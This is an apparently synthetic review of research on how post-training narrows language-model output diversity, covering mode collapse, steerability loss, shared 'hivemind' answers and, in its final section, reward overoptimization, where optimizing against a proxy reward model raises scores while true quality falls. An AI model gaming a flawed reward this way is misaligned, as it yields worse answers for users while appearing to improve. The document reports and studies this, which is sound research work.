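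Comparing correct answers across models is also imperfect because each model's score covers a different set of problems. The measure requires at least two correct answers to a problem, so the base model's score leaves out problems it rarely solves. Think's score covers more of these hard problems. The comparison therefore understates the narrowing if hard problems allow more distinct solutions, and overstates it if they allow fewer.

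For math, "narrowing" refers only to the answer the user sees, because Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring variety. A model could try several approaches in its reasoning and still present its conclusion in much the same way each time.

A smaller variety of correct answers doesn't always reduce the chance of finding one. In sixteen tries, the base model gave at least one correct answer on 50% of geometry problems, compared with 60% for Think and 63% for Instruct. But on TruthfulQA, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell from 28.5% for the base model to about 19% for both finished models, and single-try accuracy dropped slightly, from 10% to between 8% and 9%. On that test, training removed rare truthful answers without making the models more reliable.

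### Why voting over sixteen answers stops helping

A common way to use repeated samples is to take the most frequent final answer. On grade-school math, this raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80.4%. It raised Think's accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%.

Voting helped Think less partly because Think had less room to improve. All versions solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in sixteen tries, so choosing among Think's answers could have added at most about 4 points. Think must also have solved most problems nearly every time and failed on the rest nearly every time. If it had instead had a 93% chance of success on every problem, the most frequent of sixteen answers would almost always have been right, and voting would have helped more. The base model, by contrast, was right some of the time on many problems, and its wrong answers were scattered over different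 numbers, so the correct number could still get the most votes.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the small gain from voting to near-identical correct answers, which add no independent information to a vote. That can't be the direct cause, because a vote counts only the final number, not how the solution is written. Low variety and small voting gains may both result from training that makes a model settle on one answer to each problem.

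It is fairer to compare models with equal accuracy. Think with its reasoning switched off and the RL-Zero version trained on math each solved about 49% of algebra problems on one try. Voting raised accuracy by 7 points for Think and 15 points for the RL-Zero version, whose correct solutions were twice as varied. Among the finished models, Think solved more HumanEval problems than Instruct on one try (87.7% against 81.2%), but Instruct solved more in sixteen tries (98.2% against 95.7%).

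On TruthfulQA, voting made every version of the model less accurate. The most frequent answer was often the misconception the question was designed to bring out.

### Whether quality became steadier as variety fell

Karouzos and colleagues also published the spread of quality scores after each stage, which is rarely reported. The scores, from 1 to 10, came from GPT-4.1 mini, which judged answers to WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users.

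| | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Think after SFT | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| Think after DPO | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Think after RLVR | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Instruct after SFT | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| Instruct after DPO | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Instruct after RLVR | 8.0 | 1.5 |

Quality rose and became more consistent in both sequences, and SFT again made the largest difference. For Instruct, the variance in quality scores fell from 5.8 to 3.6 after SFT and to 2.3 after the last two stages. This drop fits the idea that post-training makes quality more consistent, but scores near the top of a scale also have less room to vary. The variances combine differences between prompts with differences among answers to the same prompt, so they don't show how often a user would get a bad answer by asking the same question again.

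Embedding diversity fell much more than the spread of quality. On WildBench, diversity fell by 48% from the base model to Think and by 65% to Instruct, while the standard deviation of scores fell by 17% and 38%. On stories, diversity fell by 63% for both models, and the judge overwhelmingly preferred their stories to the base model's.

### Does written-out reasoning cause the narrowing?

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out their reasoning leads the Think models to the same answer every time. They started each reply with an empty reasoning section, so the models had to answer directly. On most tasks the answers were about as alike as before, and accuracy fell by 8 points on IFEval and 32 on geometry. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that switching off reasoning can't undo it.

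The detailed results don't fully support this for summaries, where reasoning made the answers both more alike and better. Without reasoning, the finished Think model's diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and rose from 0.091 to 0.220 on news articles. But the summaries got much worse. For the news articles, the share judged better than a reference summary fell from 98% to 50%.

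The whole study has other limits. All the models have 7 billion parameters, and each stage has one training run, so the differences between sequences could partly reflect chance. The finished models went through DPO and RLVR, not the original form of RLHF with a separate reward model. Every model answered at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. Using 1.0 would have raised the base model's measured diversity by roughly an eighth, so the choice of temperature can't account for losses of around 60%. Some test questions overlapped with the training data, but the tasks with little overlap showed the same pattern.

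Some of the largest losses were on questions about values. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, Think and Instruct kept only 22% of the base model's embedding diversity. Karouzos and colleagues point out that we can't tell from this which viewpoints disappeared, or whether any did. A model that always gives the same viewpoint by default may still be able to argue for another when asked.

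### Training toward one side of a disagreement

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested that directly. They used questions about everyday choices that reasonable people make differently, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each question offers two actions, one for each side of one of six cultural differences, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained a separate copy of a model to prefer each side of each difference, using roughly 220 to 250 questions per copy.

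They then tested each copy on new questions, using a neutral prompt to measure its default and a second prompt that described one side and told the model to always follow it. A question counted as "steerable" only if the model could follow each side when told to. A model that ignored the instruction and guessed at random would succeed on a quarter of the questions, and one that always picked the same side would succeed on none.

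The clearest results come from SFT on Meta's Llama 3.1.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% |
| Followed either side when instructed | 88% | 0.9% |
| Identified which answer matched a described side | 76% | 11% |

The model came to choose the trained side even when the prompt told it to choose the other. The effect spread to questions about work and family, which the training had left out. After just 48 of more than 1,300 training updates, the model could follow instructions to choose either side on only 27% of questions.

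The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. Another model rated those answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested side and 4 was neutral. When the model was told to take the side opposed to its training, its average rating fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 afterward. The trained model still leaned toward the requested side in writing, although it almost never picked that side's answer from a list. The near-total loss on multiple-choice questions therefore overstates what a user would notice in conversation.

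### What the penalty and disagreement change

Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with RLHF on Llama 3.1 and with DPO on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Their paper uses $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty strength, but the values here are converted so that a smaller $\beta$ still means a weaker penalty. With RLHF, the model chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions at $\beta = 0.2$, 69% at 0.05 and 92% at 0.001. Its ability to follow both sides on multiple-choice questions declined at every setting, and it declined faster when the penalty was weaker.

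They also reversed the preferred answer on a random share of the training questions to represent disagreement among raters. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the default at $\beta = 0.001$ was as one-sided as with unanimous labels, at 93%. With 45% reversed, it was still 70%. The reward model trained on the 75/25 labels had learned the majority's general view and applied it to most questions, including those whose labels had been reversed. Training therefore turned a majority into near-certainty, but each question had only one label, so the experiment is closer to noisy labeling than to people disagreeing about the same question.

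The DPO runs show that a model can have a very consistent default and still adapt when someone asks for something else. At every penalty strength, the model took the trained side almost every time by default. With a strong penalty ($\beta = 2$), on more than 80% of questions it could still take either side when asked, but with a weaker one ($\beta = 0.05$) it could do so on fewer than 25%.

A strong penalty gave no such protection to free-form answers after RLHF. The average score for following instructions fell from 6.28 to 4.31 with a strong penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), but only to 5.38 with a weak one ($\beta = 0.001$). The penalty's design may explain this. To avoid sampling, Dierking and colleagues applied it only to the relative probabilities of the two supplied answers, so the rest of the model's output could change freely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the chance that the model would answer a multiple-choice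 question with either of the two answer letters fell from more than 90% to 13%. Ordinary RLHF penalizes changes to the whole output distribution, so this result is weak evidence about the usual KL penalty.

### Can't follow, or won't?

A model might fail to take the other side because it can no longer identify which answer that side would give, or because it can but gives its trained answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues designed a recognition test to distinguish these cases. The model is given a description of one side and must pick which of the two answers fits it. The prompt also states that the question isn't about the model's own preference. If a model passes this test but won't give the matching answer when instructed, it has retained the relevant information but isn't using it.

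Recognition and steerability usually declined together, and the model also failed the recognition test on most of the questions where it failed to follow instructions. This suggests that the model can't follow the other side. But its recognition score was 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had simply forgotten what the two sides stand for should score about 25%, while one with a habit of choosing the trained answer, whatever the question, would score lower.

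The results of the next experiment are also better explained by a habit than by lost knowledge. Dierking and colleagues gave the narrowed models a short course of SFT on recognition questions alone. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, higher than before any training, while the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. Free-form answers also became easy to steer again. A few hundred questions seem more likely to have undone a habit than to have retaught the models everything about the other side. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from practice on a closely related task, since the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording.

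A smaller test with political survey questions makes the link between the two abilities less certain. One-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training afterward raised both to about 65%.

All of these experiments used much narrower training than a commercial assistant receives. Each model learned to prefer one side of one cultural difference, with no other tasks to keep it flexible, and each setting was run only once. Dierking and colleagues present the results as a test of what one-sided pressure does, not as a description of released models.

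### Setting a target for how often each view appears

Recognition training makes other views available on request, but the default stays one-sided. For prompts on which a developer wants several views to appear without being asked for, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target $q(s)$ for how often each viewpoint $s$ should appear, and training adds a second penalty to the RLHF objective:

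$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p_\pi(s)$ is the share of the model's answers that express viewpoint $s$, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the new penalty. If $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ is the mixture of viewpoints at the ordinary RLHF optimum, the new optimum has the mixture

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-w}\, q(s)^{w}, \qquad w = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + \beta}$$

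Suppose ordinary RLHF would express one of two views 98% of the time and the target is an even split. With $\kappa = \beta$, the weight $w$ is one half and the more common view appears 87.5% of the time. With $\kappa = 9\beta$, it appears about 60% of the time. The relative probabilities of answers that express the same view don't change, so in theory the method changes how often each view appears without making the answers that express it worse.

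It also prevents a view from disappearing when the ordinary KL penalty is very weak. As $\beta$ approaches zero with $\kappa$ fixed, the odds between two views approach their target odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\kappa}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their best available rewards. With an even target, a gap of 0.5 and $\kappa = 1$, the split would be about 62 to 38, whereas under ordinary RLHF the lower-scoring view would vanish. Differential smoothing and MARA spread probability among good answers according to their rewards, while this method lets the developer choose the mixture separately.

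One judge model identifies the prompts the target applies to, and another rates each answer on a seven-point scale between the two sides. Estimating the mixture for every prompt would take too many samples, so Dierking and colleagues match it across all the relevant prompts together. This requirement is weaker because a model could meet an even target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Someone who asked the same question again would still get the same view.

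Two runs tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each rewarding one side of one cultural difference while setting a target mixture for another. In the first run, the model's average probability for the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, and the divergence from the target on the other difference fell from 0.58 to 0.24 nats. In the second, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67 nats, a proportionally smaller improvement, because many questions involved both differences and the reward conflicted with the target. The same judge model supplied the training signal and measured the result, and neither run tested whether the model could still take a particular side when instructed.

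## Observations of released models

Most people who study language models have only the finished model and perhaps its base model, without copies saved between training stages. They infer the effect of training from how the two differ. Released models are often larger and far more widely used than those in the controlled experiments. But developers change many things between the base model and the assistant and often don't publish them all, which makes the cause of any difference harder to establish.

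### The text-davinci-002 episode

The belief that RLHF causes mode collapse comes in large part from *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an essay by janus, the pseudonym of a researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. It described text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered to developers at the time. When janus asked the model "are bugs real?", it gave almost the same reply on every try, that there is no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on each token. The GPT-3 base model, davinci, gave much more varied replies. For a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, slightly higher for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97.

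A low temperature couldn't fully explain this. Raising it to 1.4 made little difference, and by 1.9 the text had turned into nonsense without becoming usefully varied. When janus rewrote a sentence partway through a reply, the model usually continued sensibly from the new sentence and then returned to its old conclusion, in one case word for word.

The essay's original title ended with "due to RLHF." janus later added a correction, because several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not use RLHF to train text-davinci-002. By then janus had spent months discussing the model's "RLHF" behavior with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI then disclosed that it had trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI did use RLHF to train the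 next version, text-davinci-003. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the same difference.

A follow-up essay, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003 and found that the preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts for random numbers, no model consistently had the lowest entropy. The follow-up also retested a story in which text-davinci-002 had kept making the narrator walk out. The older davinci model also made the narrator walk out in six of ten attempts, although the low temperature of 0.3 also favored the most likely ending.

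These tests don't rule out that RLHF reduces variety, either. Readers pointed out that OpenAI had built both newer models on code-davinci-002, so comparing them with davinci didn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. One reader found that text-davinci-003 wrote much less varied poetry than text-davinci-002. The same reader argued that next-token entropy can miss this kind of sameness, and cited an example from *Mysteries of mode collapse* in which OpenAI trained a model too hard for positive sentiment and its text ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model could still have high next-token entropy if its wording varied on the way to the same ending.

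Knowing how text-davinci-002 was trained doesn't establish what caused its behavior. Some of the highly rated samples it was trained on may have come from models trained with RLHF, in which case it could have learned their habits by imitation. The follow-up describes this as less likely because text-davinci-003 lacked the preference for 97. But text-davinci-003 came later, so it can't have produced those samples. The behavior could therefore have come from imitating RLHF models, from ordinary SFT or from a difference in pretraining.

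### Random choices

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, removed one of these uncertainties by comparing a single base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 (in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters), with four models trained from it. Three come from successive stages of the open Tulu 3 recipe: SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning. The fourth is Meta's own Instruct model, which combines SFT, DPO and rejection sampling. None of the four shows the effect of the original form of RLHF on its own.

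In the first experiment, each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, and 1,500 valid answers were collected. The base models slightly favored 7. The trained models favored it much more, and Meta's Instruct model chose it most of the time. By a standard measure, the trained models' answers were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. The SFT models were the least affected of the trained models. Raising the smaller trained models' temperature until their token entropy at least matched the base model's didn't make their choices as even as the base model's, because much of the extra probability went to invalid answers.

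When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, three of the four large trained models produced a more even overall mix than the base model because they avoided repeats. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats, and contain none only about once in 650 tries. The base models most often produced three repeats, while every trained model most often produced none.

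The models also played rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places, games in which a predictable player is at a disadvantage. The opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. The table gives the 70-billion-parameter models' wins minus losses, in percentage points.

| | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
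|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tulu after SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu after reinforcement learning | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's Instruct model | −50 | −38 |

SFT did slightly more damage than DPO in hide-and-seek, but DPO did about twice as much as SFT in rock-paper-scissors. The last Tulu stage added little in either game, so the loss came from both imitation training (SFT) and preference training (DPO).

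The reward used in RLHF can't measure whether a model chooses randomly, because the reward model scores one answer at a time. If someone asks for a random number, 7 is as good an answer as 4, and its score doesn't depend on how often the model has said 7 to other people. Training could also amplify any slight preference for 7 among raters.

### Original poems and preferred poems

West and Potts also compared poems by the base model, Meta's Instruct model and the finished Tulu model, all with 70 billion parameters. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, such as coffee or sleep. People compared the poems in pairs, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately.

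| Contests won, out of four | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's Instruct model | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Finished Tulu model | 0 | 2 | 2 |

People tended to prefer the more pleasant poems (a rank correlation of 0.34), while originality was almost unrelated to preference (−0.08). Training on such preferences would therefore favor pleasant poems without rewarding originality.

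The single best poem wins a contest, which helps a model whose work is uneven. The base model won one of the four preference contests, but its poems had the worst median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15. This fits the idea that post-training improves the typical answer more than the best one. But each model wrote only five poems on each of four topics, so one unusually good poem could decide a contest.

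### How many next steps are plausible

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured narrowing beyond the special cases of random numbers and poems, on tasks including exam questions, news writing and stories. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token. A model that always had four equally likely next tokens would have a branching factor of 4. They mostly compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 50 samples per prompt.

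The chat models' branching factor was usually between a fifth and a half of the base models'. The gap could be much larger at the start of an answer, where in one case the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 is equivalent to about 250,000 equally likely openings, and a factor of 1.2 to about 2.5. Post-training made more difference to the branching factor than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

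The branching factor also fell over the course of answers from base models, which have had no post-training, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. To test the cause, Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had already written with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. Conditioning on its own text evidently makes a model more predictable, and post-training starts this decline from a lower level.

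One set of open checkpoints included both DPO and PPO, so the effect of RLHF can be seen more directly. On story writing, the branching factor fell from 4.05 for the base model to 2.35 after SFT, then to 2.17 after either PPO or DPO. RLHF thus accounted for about a tenth of the total fall. In OLMo 2, where only SFT and DPO checkpoints were available, SFT caused the larger reduction in the 7-billion-parameter model (42% against 20%), but DPO caused the larger one in the 13-billion-parameter model (26% against 15%). No single stage is always responsible, as was also the case for the loss of embedding diversity.

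A version of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on the model's latest answers preserved more variety in its outputs than ordinary DPO did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the fresh samples exposed the model to neglected answers. But PPO also learns from fresh samples, and it reduced variety as much as ordinary DPO did, so another part of the training method may be responsible.

A lower branching factor can make a model's accuracy less sensitive to sampling settings without making the model much more accurate under the usual ones. Yang and colleagues tested models on science and math exam questions under several sampling settings. With the usual settings, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model answered 78.0% correctly and its Instruct version 78.5%. At temperature 1 with no unlikely tokens removed, the base model fell to 63.5% and the Instruct version only to 75.9%. This protection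 was weaker in smaller models. The 8-billion-parameter Instruct model fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, a relative loss of 20%, compared with 31% for its base model.

The large Instruct model also scored more consistently than its base model at the usual settings. When Yang and colleagues repeatedly drew one answer per question, the standard deviation of the score was 27.8 points for the base model and 16.4 for the Instruct version. Their average accuracy was almost the same, so the Instruct model's success rates on individual questions must have been closer to 0% or 100%.

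### Predicting text that other people wrote

Base models also lose some of their ability to predict ordinary text when they become assistants. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and an early OLMo model with chat versions that they describe as trained with RLHF. The chat versions predicted the next token less accurately than their base models on all nine collections of text tested, which included web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent news and conversations with assistants.

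Some of this loss follows from the mathematics. The RLHF optimum predicts text from the reference model worse than the reference model does, by an average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is never negative. In the three-class example at $\beta = 0.25$, the gap is 3.4 nats per answer, mainly because bad answers made up half of the reference distribution and are 320 times less likely under the optimum.

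The chat models were also worse at predicting the conversations, even though these are much closer to what they learned from. They still did worse after Li and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on the text they had to predict. If post-training had only hidden the original ability, one might expect this extra training to restore it. Li and colleagues still consider it possible that the ability is only hidden, because they tried only ordinary fine-tuning.

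The chat models were highly confident mainly on their own text. There, the most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On human-written text, the chat models were slightly less confident than the base models. Users see only the text a model writes, which is where it is most predictable.

Li and colleagues examined this predictability over full answers by sampling 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from Llama 2 base and chat models. They restricted the base model's sampling more tightly, so that both models had a similar variety of short word sequences. The chat model still repeated long passages far more. On average, its most common string of ten tokens appeared in 60 of the 100 answers. When asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript, it built nearly all its answers around the same phrases, with varied text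 in between.

Li and colleagues propose that these phrases work as an outline that keeps a long answer on course. They think a model may have to lose some predictive breadth to act reliably toward a goal. This would explain why narrowing often accompanies better answers, but their comparisons don't test whether removing the repeated phrases would make answers worse. The earlier results with differential smoothing suggest that at least some narrowing is avoidable.

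### Do different models give the same answers?

Users might escape one model's habits by switching to another, unless both models share them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from records of real chatbot use. They chose 100 of these requests, sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

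A model's answers to the same request were very similar. In 79% of cases, their average embedding similarity exceeded 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors about time and saw two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver."

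Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, challenged both the picture and the measure. They collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had a language model label what each one compared time to. They also labeled 2,150 answers that the original team had collected from 43 open models.

| Share of answers containing the comparison | New answers | Original team's answers |
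|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The answers therefore have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. In the new data, much of the variety comes from 132 answers that offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 that gave just one, 85% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. The correction removes the second cluster, but the answers are still concentrated on the river. It also matters for remedies, because models can already produce other metaphors, though they rarely do. Time was also an unusually favorable example for showing concentration, as it was among the least varied of twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

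Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the similarity scores is more general. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, whose similarity is only about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to one request share a topic and often a format, so they will score much higher even if they contain different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much higher, first by using a language model to sort answers by idea and then by grouping the embeddings.

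| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Pairs reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |

A similarity of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. But the original pairs still passed that threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so part of the effect remains, though its size is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues describe their 61% as a share of pairs, but the accompanying plot shows averages over whole sets of answers. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also describes the comparison with unrelated requests as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

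Neither team has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might choose that comparison very often too. The models would be reproducing a human habit if 80% of people chose it, but greatly exaggerating that habit if only 20% did. Human answers have become difficult to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues discarded a small pilot with online workers because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Even with a human baseline, finding the cause would require comparing each assistant with its own base model.

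### How easily a prompt restores variety

Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, but most answers remained similar. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a reanalysis found no good evidence that this method increases variety. They instead tried five new wordings of the metaphor request on all twelve topics and fifteen models. With the most effective wording, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of how many directions the answers take in the embedding space rose from 13.8 to 44.8.

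The gain in ideas was smaller. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of answers that the labeling model couldn't classify rose from 20% to about 40%, and nobody rated the quality of the new metaphors. Like verbalized sampling, the new wordings increase the variety of a model's answers without changing what it writes by default.

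*Artificial Hivemind* also compares the scores of six leading reward models with human ratings of 750 answers to open-ended requests, each rating averaged over 25 people. Agreement was noticeably weaker among answers that people considered about equally good. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to answers of equal merit, differences that training would then amplify. Part of the drop in agreement is a statistical effect, because any correlation tends to shrink when the range of quality is narrower.

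### Writing with a model's help

Similarity among a model's outputs matters more if it carries over into what people write. In *Does writing with language models reduce content diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3 or with InstructGPT. Compared with essays written alone, essays by different people were more alike when written with InstructGPT, but not when written with GPT-3, the base model. The text people wrote themselves remained as varied, so the similarity came mainly from the model's suggestions. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing post-training, but it can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT because InstructGPT went through both.

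Doshi and Hauser (2024) also measured quality, in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with these ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and less creative writers gained the most. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the model, but the stories written with its ideas were also more similar to one another. The experiment did not include a base model, and any shared source of ideas might have had a similar effect.

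In a larger experiment, by contrast, seeing many AI ideas made the collection of ideas more varied but did not make individual ideas more creative. In *How AI ideas affect the creativity, diversity, and evolution of human ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people example ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants, then asked each person for an idea of their own. Each group's ideas became examples for later participants, so effects could build up over time. Using AI therefore does not always make people's ideas more alike. The effect may depend on whether a model supplies the text itself, a starting idea or a few examples among many.

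### Why RLHF can't take all the blame for shared habits

Two assistants may give the same answer because their base models learned from much the same internet text. They may also have learned from each other, through distillation or through pretraining on web pages, which now contain a lot of model-written text. If the two models that supplied Olmo 3 Think's SFT answers often used a particular metaphor, Olmo 3 could have picked it up before preference training began. Jiang and colleagues name shared data and synthetic text as possible causes but leave the question open.

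Preference training can also make models more alike by amplifying what they already share. Suppose two separately trained base models each compare time to a river 40% of the time and to each of the same twelve other things 5% of the time. Their metaphors match in 19% of paired samples. If preference training squares these probabilities and rescales them, as typicality bias would if $\alpha$ equaled $\beta$, the river's share rises to 84% and the two models match 71% of the time. This result depends on both stages of training, because preference training amplified a metaphor that was already the most common in both models after pretraining.

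To find out which training stage makes models similar, researchers could take several base models with different pretraining data, give each the same SFT and RLHF, and measure how similar the models are after each stage. If the base models were already similar, pretraining would be the main source. If similarity jumped after SFT, the main source would be imitation of the same answers. Only a further rise after RLHF, with the earlier stages held fixed, would be evidence that RLHF itself makes models more similar. Even then, researchers would need to repeat the test with different preference data, since a shared reward model could make any set of models more alike.

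## Consistently wrong answers and rare bad ones

RLHF can fail in two ways that need different remedies. If the reward is higher for the wrong kind of answer, successful training makes wrong answers common, and the model will probably repeat the mistake if asked again. If the reward is accurate, training makes bad answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so a model with enough users will still produce many.

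### When the reward rises and quality falls

A reward model only estimates what people want. Optimizing a language model too hard against it can raise its scores while making the answers worse, which researchers call reward overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in the classic study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against each proxy using best-of-n or PPO.

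The proxy's score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the change in the true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. A larger $a$ means a bigger initial improvement, and a larger $b$ means an earlier decline. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance of the peak, which is four times the divergence, according to the first formula. PPO loses its gain at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak, according to the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

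Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times didn't. A larger language model started out better and gained less from training than a smaller one, yet its true score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The KL penalty kept the model closer to the original model, but it didn't improve the true score at any given divergence, so it worked like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

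### Why more training can make answers worse

Random errors in the reward can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus unrelated noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Half of any gain in the proxy's score is then real, and half comes from picking answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. The answers improve by less than the proxy's score does, but they never get worse.

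Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the proxy being unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Optimization then moves the model toward the answers the proxy scores least accurately.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* has an example with three answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference model gives the first two 49% probability each and the third 2%. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. If the feature scores 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, as assumed in the table, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

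| | Good | Fair | Poor | Mean reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 68% | 28% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 14% | 0.002% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, most of the probability moves from the fair answer to the good one. Once the fair answer has little probability left, a stronger shift mainly moves probability from the good answer to the poor one. At $\beta = 0.02$, the model gives the poor answer quite consistently. Someone who checked the reward on ordinary samples from the reference model would have noticed little wrong, because the reward ranks the two common answers correctly.

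Real reward models learn irrelevant features too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that gave high scores to answers containing apologies. Another example is the earlier finding that rewarding length alone could win comparisons.

### What later work has changed

DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

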